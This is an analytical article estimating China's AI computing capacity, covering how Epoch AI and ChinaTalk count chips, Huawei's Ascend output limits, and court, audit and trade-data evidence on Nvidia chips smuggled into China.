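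Sales totals also include some chips that are not yet in use. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia records revenue when it delivers chips to its immediate customer, often a company that still has to assemble them into servers.

### Assigning the chips to owners

Analysts who know how many chips Nvidia sold still have to work out who has them. For the largest buyers, Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statements that its top four or five customers account for about half of its data centre revenue. It divides that half among Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against what each company spent on equipment. In 2025, for example, it raised Meta's share from 11% to about 13% because Meta's spending had grown quickly.

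China's chips are easier to count in one respect, because almost every A800, H800 and H20 went there. Epoch AI uses Nvidia's disclosures about its revenue from China to estimate how many A100s Chinese firms bought before the controls. It assigns all of Huawei's chips to Chinese customers, and it puts chips it can't assign to a known buyer in a category called "Other".

Using this method, Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that Chinese companies owned a little over 1 million H100e of AI compute at the end of 2025, just over 5% of the world total of about 20 million. Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of the Chinese companies' compute. The five American giants owned more than 70% of the world total, and Google alone owned about a quarter.

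The 5% figure for China's share left out chips that Chinese firms rented and chips that were smuggled in. Smuggled Nvidia chips were counted under "Other" or under the company that claimed to be buying them. Epoch AI added an estimate of smuggled chips on 30 April (*Changelog*, 2026). *AI and the American Dream*, Feith's (2026) testimony to a US Senate committee, gives the median estimate as roughly 660,000 H100e. Moving that many from "Other" to China raises China's share from just over 5% to about 8.5%. The jump between figures from early April and May therefore comes from the change in accounting rather than from new deliveries.

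On 15 April, Epoch AI corrected a bookkeeping error that was larger than the median estimate of all smuggled chips. It had listed Oracle's Nvidia chips separately without subtracting them from "Other", so they were counted twice, which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100 equivalents, or around 5%.

The error still had little effect on China's share. Removing 1 million H100e from a total of 21 million raises a 5.2% share to about 5.5%. An error of the same size in China's own row would have roughly doubled the Chinese figure. For comparisons between countries, the row an error is in therefore matters more than its size.

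The correction brought the ownership total back into line with Epoch AI's separate sales total. Comparing the two can reveal a chip counted twice, but it can't reveal the kind of error smuggling causes, in which a chip is credited to the wrong owner and the total stays the same.

### Huawei's output

Huawei does not disclose how many AI chips it ships, and Nvidia's accounts and its customers' spending offer little information about Huawei. Analysts therefore estimate Huawei's output from the supply of parts. Making an Ascend chip requires one or more logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic), stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a factory that can join them in one package. The scarcest of these limits how many chips Huawei can finish.

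Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, reported that Huawei had received, in violation of export controls, more than 2.9 million Ascend dies made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that also makes Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI writes that Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024 through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company. A 910B contains one die and a 910C contains two, so 2.9 million dies would be enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs, or roughly 1.1 million H100e, before any losses in packaging.

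That is more than the median estimate for smuggled Nvidia chips, which doesn't include it. The dies enter national totals only when Huawei builds them into Ascend chips, so a correct count of Huawei's output already includes them. An estimate that assumes Huawei can use only dies made in China will be far too low. Patel and colleagues think Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much smaller without the Taiwanese dies.

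Memory is the tighter limit. By the same account, Chinese buyers had obtained 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, of which Samsung supplied 11.4 million directly. About 7 million of those arrived in December 2024, in the month between when the US announced new controls and when they took effect.

Epoch AI estimates how much of that stockpile was left for 2026:

- It assumes that 80% of the stacks, at 16 GB each, went to Huawei, which gives about 166 million GB.
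- Huawei's output in late 2024 and 2025 contains about 97 million GB. That covers 300,000 910Bs with 64 GB each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 GB.
- Packaging ruins some chips along with their memory. If 80% survive, making those chips used up about 122 million GB.
- The remaining 45 million GB would be enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs.

The result depends heavily on the packaging yield, the share of chips that survive packaging. At a 90% yield, the leftover memory would be enough for about 410,000 chips, but at 70% it would be enough for only about 150,000. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 because it thinks smuggled memory left more of the stockpile unused in 2025, though it calls its estimate of smuggled memory highly speculative.

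Yield matters for the dies as well, especially those from SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. A single defect can spoil a die, so large dies fail more often than small ones. In an example from Epoch AI, if 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, only about 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect density. The same calculation gives about 18% for the dies in the 910C and 35% for the smaller ones in Huawei's newer Ascend 950. The 70% is an assumption, so these figures are illustrations, not estimates of SMIC's real yields. Patel and colleagues expected that SMIC would have enough capacity by the end of 2025 and that memory would limit Huawei's production.

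Published estimates differ partly because they count different things. The table gives Epoch AI's own H100e figures. The H100e figures for the other estimates are based on 0.34 H100e for a 910B, 0.77 for a 910C and 2.5 for a B300.

| Source | Year of output | Published figure | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 2025 | 200,000 chips | 154,000 at most |
| Bernstein, an investment research firm | 2025 | 700,000 chips | 390,000 |
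| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 chips | 530,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 chips | 550,000 |
| IFP | 2026 | 62,000–160,000 B300-equivalents | 155,000–400,000 |
| The Japan Times | 2026 | up to 1.6 million dies | 620,000 at most |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million chips | 880,000 |

The Commerce Department's figure for 2025 is a quarter of most others. Patel and colleagues think it is wrong. Epoch AI suggests that it may cover only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain, which would exclude those with TSMC dies or Korean memory. If so, both figures could be right. The higher figure is the better guide to how much compute China has, since a 910C works the same wherever its dies came from. The lower one would better indicate how many chips Huawei can keep making after its stockpiles run out.

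The Japan Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026. At two dies per chip, that is about 800,000 chips, roughly half of Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million. Huang's figure of 6 million Nvidia Blackwells also counted dies, so it amounts to 3 million chips.

The IFP range, which Feith cited to the Senate in June, tops out at less than half of Epoch AI's figure. Some of the gap may come from memory. Half of Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips are a version of the Ascend 950 that probably uses slower, more plentiful memory instead of HBM. These chips contribute about 380,000 H100e. The other half are 430,000 910Cs from the old stockpile, 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM and 80,000 with smuggled HBM.

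In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that Chinese HBM would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026. They considered slower memory unsuitable for serving leading models at scale. Huawei now sells chips with slower memory for the first stage of answering a prompt, which depends less on memory speed. An H100e total counts these chips' full arithmetic capacity despite their slower memory, so Epoch AI's figure of 880,000 probably overstates what Huawei's output can do across all kinds of work.

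DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher, expects Chinese vendors to ship 2.1 million high-end AI chips in 2026, more than half of them from Huawei. That fits Epoch AI's count. DIGITIMES also puts Chinese vendors' share of the world market at about 13%, probably measured in chips rather than computing power.

The disagreement about Huawei hardly matters when its output is compared with American output. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, each with about a seventh of the performance. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals, Huawei's total computing power reaches only 6% of Nvidia's. IFP also found that, with no exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would gain 31 times as much compute as China in 2026. But the disagreement is serious for an estimate of China's own stock,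 because the bottom of the IFP range and Epoch AI's figure differ by about 725,000 H100e, slightly more than the median estimate of all smuggled chips.

### ChinaTalk's national total

ChinaTalk combined these sources to reach its total of 2.8 million H100e. The last column below shows the running sum as a share of a world total of 20 million.

| Category | H100e | 90% interval | Cumulative share of world total |
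|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 2.3% |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 6.8% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | 9.1% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 14.2% |

The table shows why careful estimates of China's share can be as different as 5% and 14%. Huawei supplied about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e from Chinese designers. Adding only Huawei's chips to the lawful imports gives 5.8%, which is close to Epoch AI's figure from early April. Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon, Hygon and several smaller designers account for another 200,000. Smuggled and rented chips account for the rest of the gap.

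Lawful imports are the most certain part of the count because Nvidia and AMD are public companies. ChinaTalk's least certain figure for them is the roughly 198,000 A100s from before the October 2022 controls, since Nvidia sold that model worldwide and nobody published the Chinese share. The range for chips from Chinese designers is wider, mostly because of doubts about how to convert them into H100e.

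The overall interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million is probably too wide for its stated confidence level. Its ends are almost exactly the sums of the low and high figures for the four categories. A total as low as 1.8 million would need all four categories to be near the bottom of their ranges at once, which has much less than a 5% chance unless the errors are correlated. If the errors are independent, a rough calculation gives 2.2 to 4.0 million. Some errors might offset each other, since a company that can rent all the chips it needs has less reason to buy smuggled ones. The narrower range still depends on the four category ranges being right, and those for smuggled and rented chips rest heavily on ChinaTalk's judgement.

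A second ChinaTalk author, Nick Corvino, instead estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its models. He also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e, and the two compared results only afterwards. Their agreement makes a several-fold error less likely, but both estimates are so uncertain that some of the closeness must be luck. ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude.

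China's government put the country's AI compute at 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025, according to a reader's comment on the ChinaTalk tally that cites an official speech from March 2026. If that figure is for 16-bit computation, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, not far below ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China. It is also almost exactly twice the official 16-bit total for June 2025, so either capacity doubled in six months or officials switched to 8-bit figures. If they switched, capacity hardly grew and was still about 800,000 H100e at the end of the year.

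ChinaTalk's total is also becoming outdated, because most of its chip counts stop around the end of 2025. The tally probably dates from spring 2026, since it mentions the Supermicro indictment of March 2026 but not the smuggling estimate that Epoch AI added on 30 April. Huawei's output in 2026 alone could nearly double the figure for Chinese designers. The world total has grown even faster. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 23 million H100e in 2026, more than the 20 million that ChinaTalk used as the world's entire stock. China could therefore have far more compute than the tally shows, but a smaller share of the world total.

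## What the evidence shows about smuggled chips

ChinaTalk's tally of 2.8 million H100e includes 452,000 H100e of smuggled chips, but nobody has counted that many. Sales figures can't show where a chip ended up, so the evidence comes from court cases, inspections, customs data and people who talk to reporters. The best evidence tends to cover small quantities. One plea deal supports a figure of 1,776 chips, while the largest claim, of about 240,000 chips, comes from two unnamed people.

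### Guilty pleas and smaller prosecutions

A plea deal concerns Hao Global, a company in Missouri City, Texas. Epoch AI, which keeps a database of alleged smuggling cases, infers from the deal that 1,776 H100s reached China. The better-known figure for the case is $160 million, but Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, notes that this includes chips the company only tried to export. At $25,000 per chip, the price in two other cases in Epoch AI's database, 1,776 H100s would cost about $44 million. Chips accounting for more than two thirds of the $160 million may therefore never have reached China.

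In a Florida case, prosecutors told the court that a ring had shipped 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025, according to Fortune (2026). The A100 is an older chip, so the 400 amount to only 126 H100e. Agents stopped two further attempts, one involving ten supercomputers with H100s and the other 50 H200s. Some cases may involve no completed shipment. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes chips worth "millions of dollars" that three defendants allegedly sought for shipment through Thailand, but this is not evidence that any arrived.

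Dennis adds up four federal cases and gets $974 million. The Supermicro case accounts for $510 million of that. Another $300 million comes from a case that prosecutors brought in October 2026 against the owner of Earthmade Computer, who allegedly shipped servers from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur and on to China. The total is only a rough guide, since it combines deliveries, attempted exports and, for the Florida ring, payments received. Using the larger figure from the Supermicro case would raise it to nearly $3 billion.

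### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, along with Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, an outside broker. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that the three had a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", order servers as if for its own use, and that a logistics firm then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

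Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors explicitly allege that at least $510 million of them went to China in the few weeks from late April to mid-May 2025 alone. The indictment also alleges that "most" of the servers Company-1 ordered went to China, which would mean more than $1.25 billion.

Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion would have bought about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, totaling 141,000 H100e. With the same mix of chips, $510 million would buy about 29,000 H100e, and "most" of the $2.5 billion would buy at least 70,000. The number of servers is less clear, because an FBI official quoted in the press release referred to "hundreds of servers", but $510 million would have bought about 2,000 at eight chips per server.

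The best evidence that the servers had left Company-1's warehouses is that the defendants allegedly staged dummy servers there, which they would have had little reason to do if they still had the real ones. Prosecutors say they set up thousands of these non-working replicas for an audit by Supermicro in August 2025, then reused some for an inspection by the Commerce Department. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers.

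Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). The court has reportedly moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026), though that date comes from a repost of a little-known site. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case.

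Sun's plea is strong evidence that there was a scheme, but weaker evidence of its size. Conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime, so a defendant can admit to it without a court finding how many servers arrived. The $510 million and $2.5 billion figures are still allegations against Liaw.

The servers' power needs also support the prosecutors' account. Press reports name the recipient of the servers as OBON, a firm in Bangkok. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, notes that they would have needed more than 100 MW of data centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. The 100 MW figure seems right, or even low, since at about 2.2 kilowatts for each B200 and 1.5 for each H200, the 80,000 chips in Epoch AI's figure would need nearly 150 MW of IT power. An obscure company would have had to take over a large share of the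 country's data centres, many of which presumably had tenants already.

This is strong evidence that OBON wasn't running all the servers in Thailand, but it doesn't show where they went. Some could have been in storage, where they would use no electricity, and OBON could have sent others to a third country. The evidence that servers went to China comes from the alleged messages between the defendants and brokers about delivery addresses there, and now from Sun's plea.

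### Megaspeed and Nvidia's audit

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, bought Nvidia servers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia. This was generally legal, but US officials suspect that some of the chips went to China. Unlike in the Supermicro case, no one has been publicly charged over the missing chips, and most of the evidence comes from Nvidia's attempts to find them.

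Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. In late 2025, at the US government's request, Nvidia audited the company and found about 86,000 of the chips. The 50,000 it didn't find were mostly Blackwells, and Epoch AI estimates their computing power at about 111,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

Nvidia has since described the results in several ways. In mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that its checks had found everything where it should be (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). In December it said it had checked more warehouses and that the missing hardware was there, but it did not say how many chips they held. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, and by November 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was saying the company had "counted every one".

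Nvidia may have had an innocent reason for saying that nothing was missing. Bloomberg found that the count Nvidia gave US officials of chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners was 50,000 too low. If Nvidia's inspectors used the same incomplete records, 86,000 chips could have looked like a full inventory, though this would not explain where the other 50,000 were.

Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them denied holding any of Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia would not discuss the discrepancy with Bloomberg. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang later told senators that inspectors had the impression Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". Huang gave this as the reason Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on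 No-Sales List After Records Request* adds that US investigators had asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records the month before.

Megaspeed continued to receive chips after sales to it were banned. Malaysian trade records list at least 17,544 GB300s, worth about $787 million, that it imported in November 2025. At roughly $45,000 each, these were probably single chips rather than pairs, so they would add about 44,000 H100e. Partners may have held them in stock or bought them before the ban. Nvidia evidently could not control everything that reached one of its largest customers in the region, and might not have known about all of it.

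Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. In November 2026 it hired a US law firm to count its Nvidia chips, according to the Thai news site posttoday (2026). The Supermicro allegations suggest that inspectors who count boxes or read stickers could be looking at dummies, so they would need to switch on the servers and read the serial numbers from the chips themselves. A count in late 2026 also couldn't establish where the chips had been a year earlier.

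The audit is so far consistent with anywhere from zero to about 50,000 smuggled chips. The number could be near 50,000 only if Nvidia's later statements were badly wrong. But those statements are weak evidence that the number is zero, because Nvidia hasn't published how many chips it found in the additional warehouses.

### Seizures and government purchases

Customs officers have caught some shipments in transit. In June 2026, Malaysian officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport seized 72 servers declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). (The amount in the title is in Singapore dollars.) In October they seized another 30 servers, worth about $12.2 million. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reported that officials linked the shipment to a syndicate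 behind five smuggling attempts.

At eight chips per server, the two seizures would come to about 800 chips. The seizures are good evidence that shipments were falsely declared and that Malaysia is used as a transit point, but none of the chips reached a buyer. Malaysian officials didn't name the destinations, saying only that both shipments were bound for elsewhere in Asia. Some diverted chips end up outside China. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identifies several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through Hong Kong, and at least one says it gets them from Malaysia.

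Chinese government records are better evidence that chips arrived, because the information comes from the buyers. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, reviewed purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes from July 2025 to January 2026. It found at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, as part of much larger contracts with suppliers that lacked credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry.

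C4ADS also used trade data to identify 50 shipments, together worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At about $31,000 per chip, the average in the Supermicro case, that would be about 430 chips.

C4ADS thinks both figures almost certainly understate the true volume, because it counted only chips that the documents named explicitly. That seems right, since private companies don't have to publish their purchases, and a contract for "AI servers" that doesn't name the chip would not count. But we can't reliably scale up from 56, because nobody knows what share of purchases appears in such records. Some of the chips may also not have been smuggled, since a university could have bought second-hand A100s that arrived before the controls.

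### The gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade figures

Trade statistics cover far more hardware than a search of individual contracts does. When one country exports goods to another, both normally record the trade, so analysts can compare their figures. Juniewicz compared them for servers in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

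Smuggling could produce that $3.2 billion gap. An importer in China, where selling restricted chips is legal, can declare a server fairly safely. The exporter in Malaysia has more reason to mislabel it, because an accurate declaration might attract US investigators. If every missing server contained smuggled AI chips at Supermicro's average price and mix, the gap would represent about 100,000 chips, or 180,000 H100e. If the declared values were black-market prices, which Epoch AI says can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, the total would be 90,000 to 120,000 H100e.

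Gaps between two countries' trade figures are common, though, and most have nothing to do with smuggling:

- **Indirect routes.** Countries usually record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they are going next. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a distributor in Singapore, which sells it on to China, Malaysia records an export to Singapore and China records an import from Malaysia.
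- **Goods in transit.** Servers that only pass through a free-trade zone may not appear in Malaysia's export figures, even when the shipment is legal.
- **Classification.** A Malaysian exporter might list a machine as computer parts and the Chinese importer might list it as a server.
- **Timing and freight.** Goods that leave in December arrive in January, and import values usually include shipping and insurance. These differences are far too small to explain a sixfold gap.

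The most serious alternative to smuggling seems to be that lawful goods took indirect routes. These could have included H20 servers until April 2025, and ordinary servers with no AI chips at any time. Juniewicz's phrase "consistent with" smuggling is therefore appropriate. It would help to check whether Malaysia's exports to Singapore and Hong Kong exceed what those places recorded as staying there. The average price would also be useful, since a server with eight restricted chips costs about $250,000 and an ordinary one costs far less.

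Smuggling could also exceed the trade gap, which leaves out chips that came through other countries and any that the Chinese importer also mislabelled. For example, the gap wouldn't include OBON's servers if they went straight from Thailand to China. It could include chips from Megaspeed's Malaysian sites, so adding it to the missing 50,000 might count the same chips twice.

Imports into Malaysia are even weaker evidence of smuggling. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023, according to 3dtested, which mirrors a Tom's Hardware article. The trade category includes cheap laptops as well as AI servers. Even if the March 2025 exports were all AI servers, $1.87 billion would buy about 60,000 chips, which need around 110 MW. Malaysia had about 1.3 GW of data centre capacity in mid-2025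 and another 3 GW under development, according to The Diplomat (2025). Malaysia could plausibly have used the servers itself, so the argument that makes OBON's orders look suspicious doesn't apply. Buyers also had a lawful reason to hurry, because a new US export rule was due to take effect in May.

### Claims from unnamed sources and a network scan

The largest number comes from a report in The Information, which Grunewald summarises. Two people who know Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive (no relation to Jensen Huang), said she helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chip shipments through Chinese companies. They said the shipments brought about 240,000 banned chips into China.

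The two figures are at least consistent with each other, since they imply about $31,000 per chip, almost the same as in the Supermicro case. If the mix of chips was also the same as in that case, 240,000 chips would equal about 420,000 H100e, more than all the known cases in Epoch AI's April 2026 database combined. However, the sources may not have had access to records, and someone who "helped arrange" a shipment may not have known where it ended up. It is also unclear how many of these chips were among Megaspeed's purchases. The claim is a reason to look for large cases that have not reached court, but the evidence is too weak to add the full 240,000 chips to a total.

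Reporting on sellers inside China is somewhat stronger, because journalists have seen contracts and photographs of the chips. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of chips between April and July 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 44,000 H100e. Supermicro's servers were popular with the sellers, and $510 million of them allegedly went to China within the same period. Much of the $1 billion could therefore be those same servers.

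Some newer evidence doesn't rely on informants. In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava said it had found 32 Nvidia B300s on the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Lava couldn't tell where the chips were. They could be outside China, where China Telecom also operates, and they could belong to a customer, since customers' machines can appear on a telecom company's network. If the chips are in China, buyers there can get one of Nvidia's newest models, but 32 B300s provide only about 80 H100e of capacity and would fill perhaps four servers.

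### Is smuggling negligible?

Nvidia's public position on smuggling has changed considerably. In May 2025, Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips to China. When Lava's findings came out, Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket". *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 Huang admitted to House investigators that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Two days later, he told senators he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips.

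Whether the amount is negligible depends on what it is compared with. The table compares it with the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips that Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025, and with the roughly 1 million H100e that Chinese companies owned at the end of that year, not counting smuggled chips. The rows overlap, so they can't be added up.

| Claim | Chips | H100e | Share of Nvidia's 7 million chips | Relative to Chinese firms' 1 million H100e |
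|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global plea deal | 1,776 | 1,776 | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| Supermicro, late April to mid-May 2025 | 16,000 | 29,000 | 0.2% | 3% |
| Supermicro, everything Company-1 bought | 80,000 | 141,000 | 1.1% | 14% |
| Megaspeed, chips missing from the first audit | 50,000 | 111,000 | 0.7% | 11% |
| Malaysia trade gap, if all smuggled AI servers | 50,000–100,000 | 90,000–180,000 | 0.7–1.5% | 9–18% |
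| Shipments linked to Alice Huang | 240,000 | 420,000 | 3.4% | 42% |

Nvidia is right that smuggling is a small part of its business. Even the largest claimed number of smuggled chips is only about 3% of the chips in the comparison. But smuggling affects estimates of China's compute much more. If "most" of Company-1's servers reached China, that one scheme supplied at least 70,000 H100e, or about 7% of what Chinese firms otherwise owned. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under the licences available since December 2025. The Supermicro scheme alone may therefore have delivered more computing power than a year of licensed H200 sales.

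Huang's testimony doesn't contradict this. In the *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), which he submitted to the Senate Banking Committee, he wrote that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought would divert them. That claim concerns what Nvidia knew, not how many chips reached China. He also wrote that no company could stop smuggling alone and that Nvidia was still investigating Megaspeed, which suggests Nvidia had not yet counted every chip.

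Dina (2026), in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*, reported on 5 December that Nvidia's directors are now also investigating possible breaches of export controls, as well as Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Nvidia also told US regulators that it had found "material weaknesses" in its controls over financial reporting. An error in Nvidia's reported revenue would affect almost every national total, but the weaknesses it described concern senior managers' conduct and their failure to report relationships. They don't yet give analysts a reason to change their sales figures, but they do make Nvidia's unpublished audit of Megaspeed a poor basis for ruling out smuggling there.

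## How the smuggled total is calculated

The known cases in Epoch AI's April 2026 database add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Some of those chips may never have reached China, and the database leaves out undiscovered schemes. Published totals for smuggling therefore come from models that correct for both problems. The correction for undiscovered schemes affects the total more than the count of known ones does.

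Epoch AI's model estimates the smuggled total twice, once from known cases of diversion and once from the market in China. Diversion is when a chip leaves its lawful supply chain, and resale is when someone then sells it to a user inside China. (If a Chinese company smuggles chips through its own shell company, the model treats the transfer between the two as a resale.) Every smuggled chip goes through both steps, so the two estimates would match if both were accurate.

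### Scaling up the known cases

The diversion side uses this calculation:

Smuggled total = known cases × share that is real and reached China ÷ detection rate

Epoch AI applies a general discount for errors in the reporting, assuming that about 80% of what the sources allege is accurate, with a 90% interval of 61% to 94%. It also sets separate ranges for the larger cases. For Supermicro, it assumes that $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion of servers reached China. For Megaspeed, the range runs from none to all of the 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's first audit.

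At the midpoints of those ranges, Supermicro contributes about 106,000 H100e and Megaspeed about 55,000. The ten smaller cases add about 30,000. Taking 80% of the sum gives roughly 150,000 H100e.

The detection rate is the share of smuggling that has come to light through indictments or reporting, including schemes in which every chip was delivered. Nobody has measured it for AI chips. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25%, influenced by estimates that authorities detect 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It expects a higher rate than for drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can often trace earlier shipments.

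Because the inputs are uncertain, the model uses Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each input from its range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times (200,000 in ChinaTalk's version). The spread of the results shows how likely each total is, if the ranges are right.

Suppose the discounted cases are fixed at 150,000 H100e and the detection rate is equally likely to be 10%, 25% or 80%. The total is then 1.5 million, 600,000 or about 190,000. The median is 600,000, but the average is about 760,000, because dividing by a small detection rate gives a very large total. The full simulation also has a long tail of high totals. Its median for the diversion side is about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

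Epoch AI gives two ranges for the detection rate. Its main text gives a 90% interval of 10–80% with a median of 25%, while a note gives 10–60% and 24.5%. The choice mostly affects the low end of the estimate, since 150,000 H100e of discounted cases implies 190,000 at a detection rate of 80% but 250,000 at 60%. The code would show which range was used, but no public copy seems to be available.

The published figures conflict on whether the rate ranges from 10% to 60% or from 10% to 80%. If the rate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, its median is the square root of the product of the two ends. That is 24.5% for 10–60%, exactly as in the note, and 28% for 10–80%. But the published results fit the wider range better. If every value within the case ranges above is equally likely, a rate of 10–80% gives a median of about 540,000 H100e and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million, almost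 the same as the published ones. A rate of 10–60% gives a median of about 620,000 and an interval of 235,000 to 1.7 million. The final simulation therefore probably used the wider range, although a different treatment of the two big cases could also explain the match.

A bigger problem is that the 25% detection rate may be too low. It implies that about 450,000 H100e of smuggled chips were still undiscovered in April 2026, more than three times everything that Company-1 bought from Supermicro. Two schemes supply 89% of the known H100e, and large schemes seem harder to hide than small ones because they need huge orders, warehouses and something to show inspectors. If so, the share of chips detected should be higher than the share of schemes detected.

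Delays in disclosure could make Epoch AI's estimate too low. The Commerce Department put a hold on shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment made the allegations public. Other investigations into 2025 shipments could also have been under way but not yet public when Epoch AI published the estimate.

Some kinds of evidence reveal almost none of the smuggled chips. C4ADS found 56 restricted chips in about six months of Chinese government purchasing records. At the annual rate in Epoch AI's model, about 140,000 smuggled chips would have reached China in that time. The overall detection rate could still be much higher, because a chip counts as detected if any kind of evidence reveals it.

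Epoch AI also writes that the true total is almost certainly above 300,000 H100e. But a curve fitted to the published median and interval of its own diversion-side estimate gives about a one-in-five chance that the total is lower.

### Counting sellers in China

The resale side doesn't need a detection rate for smuggling schemes. It estimates the size of the market from the number of sellers:

Chips smuggled per year = number of vendors × average chips per vendor ÷ share of chips sold through such vendors

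For 2024, Epoch AI's model uses a range of 38 to 150 vendors, following *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The range fits what journalists found that year. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips and spoke to 11. For 2025, when there was less reporting on the number of vendors, Epoch AI widened the range to 20 to 200.

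Sales per vendor are even less certain, with a 95% interval of 204 to 12,000 chips a year. One vendor told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

If the number of vendors and the number of chips per vendor both follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the medians for 2024 are about 75 vendors and 1,565 chips each, or 118,000 chips in total. But a few very large vendors would raise the average to about 2,700 chips each, for a total of about 200,000. The total depends heavily on these large vendors, and journalists have seen the accounts of very few of them.

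The simulation also has to specify how far vendors' sales rise and fall together. If it draws a separate volume for each of 75 vendors, the high and low values mostly cancel out, and the total usually stays within about 30% of its average. If it draws one volume and applies it to every vendor, the total can vary almost 60-fold. Epoch AI combined the two approaches, using a random shock that moves the whole market and separate variation for each vendor. This is sensible, because a shortage or a crackdown would affect all the sellers, but the reporting offers little evidence of how strong the shared shock should be.

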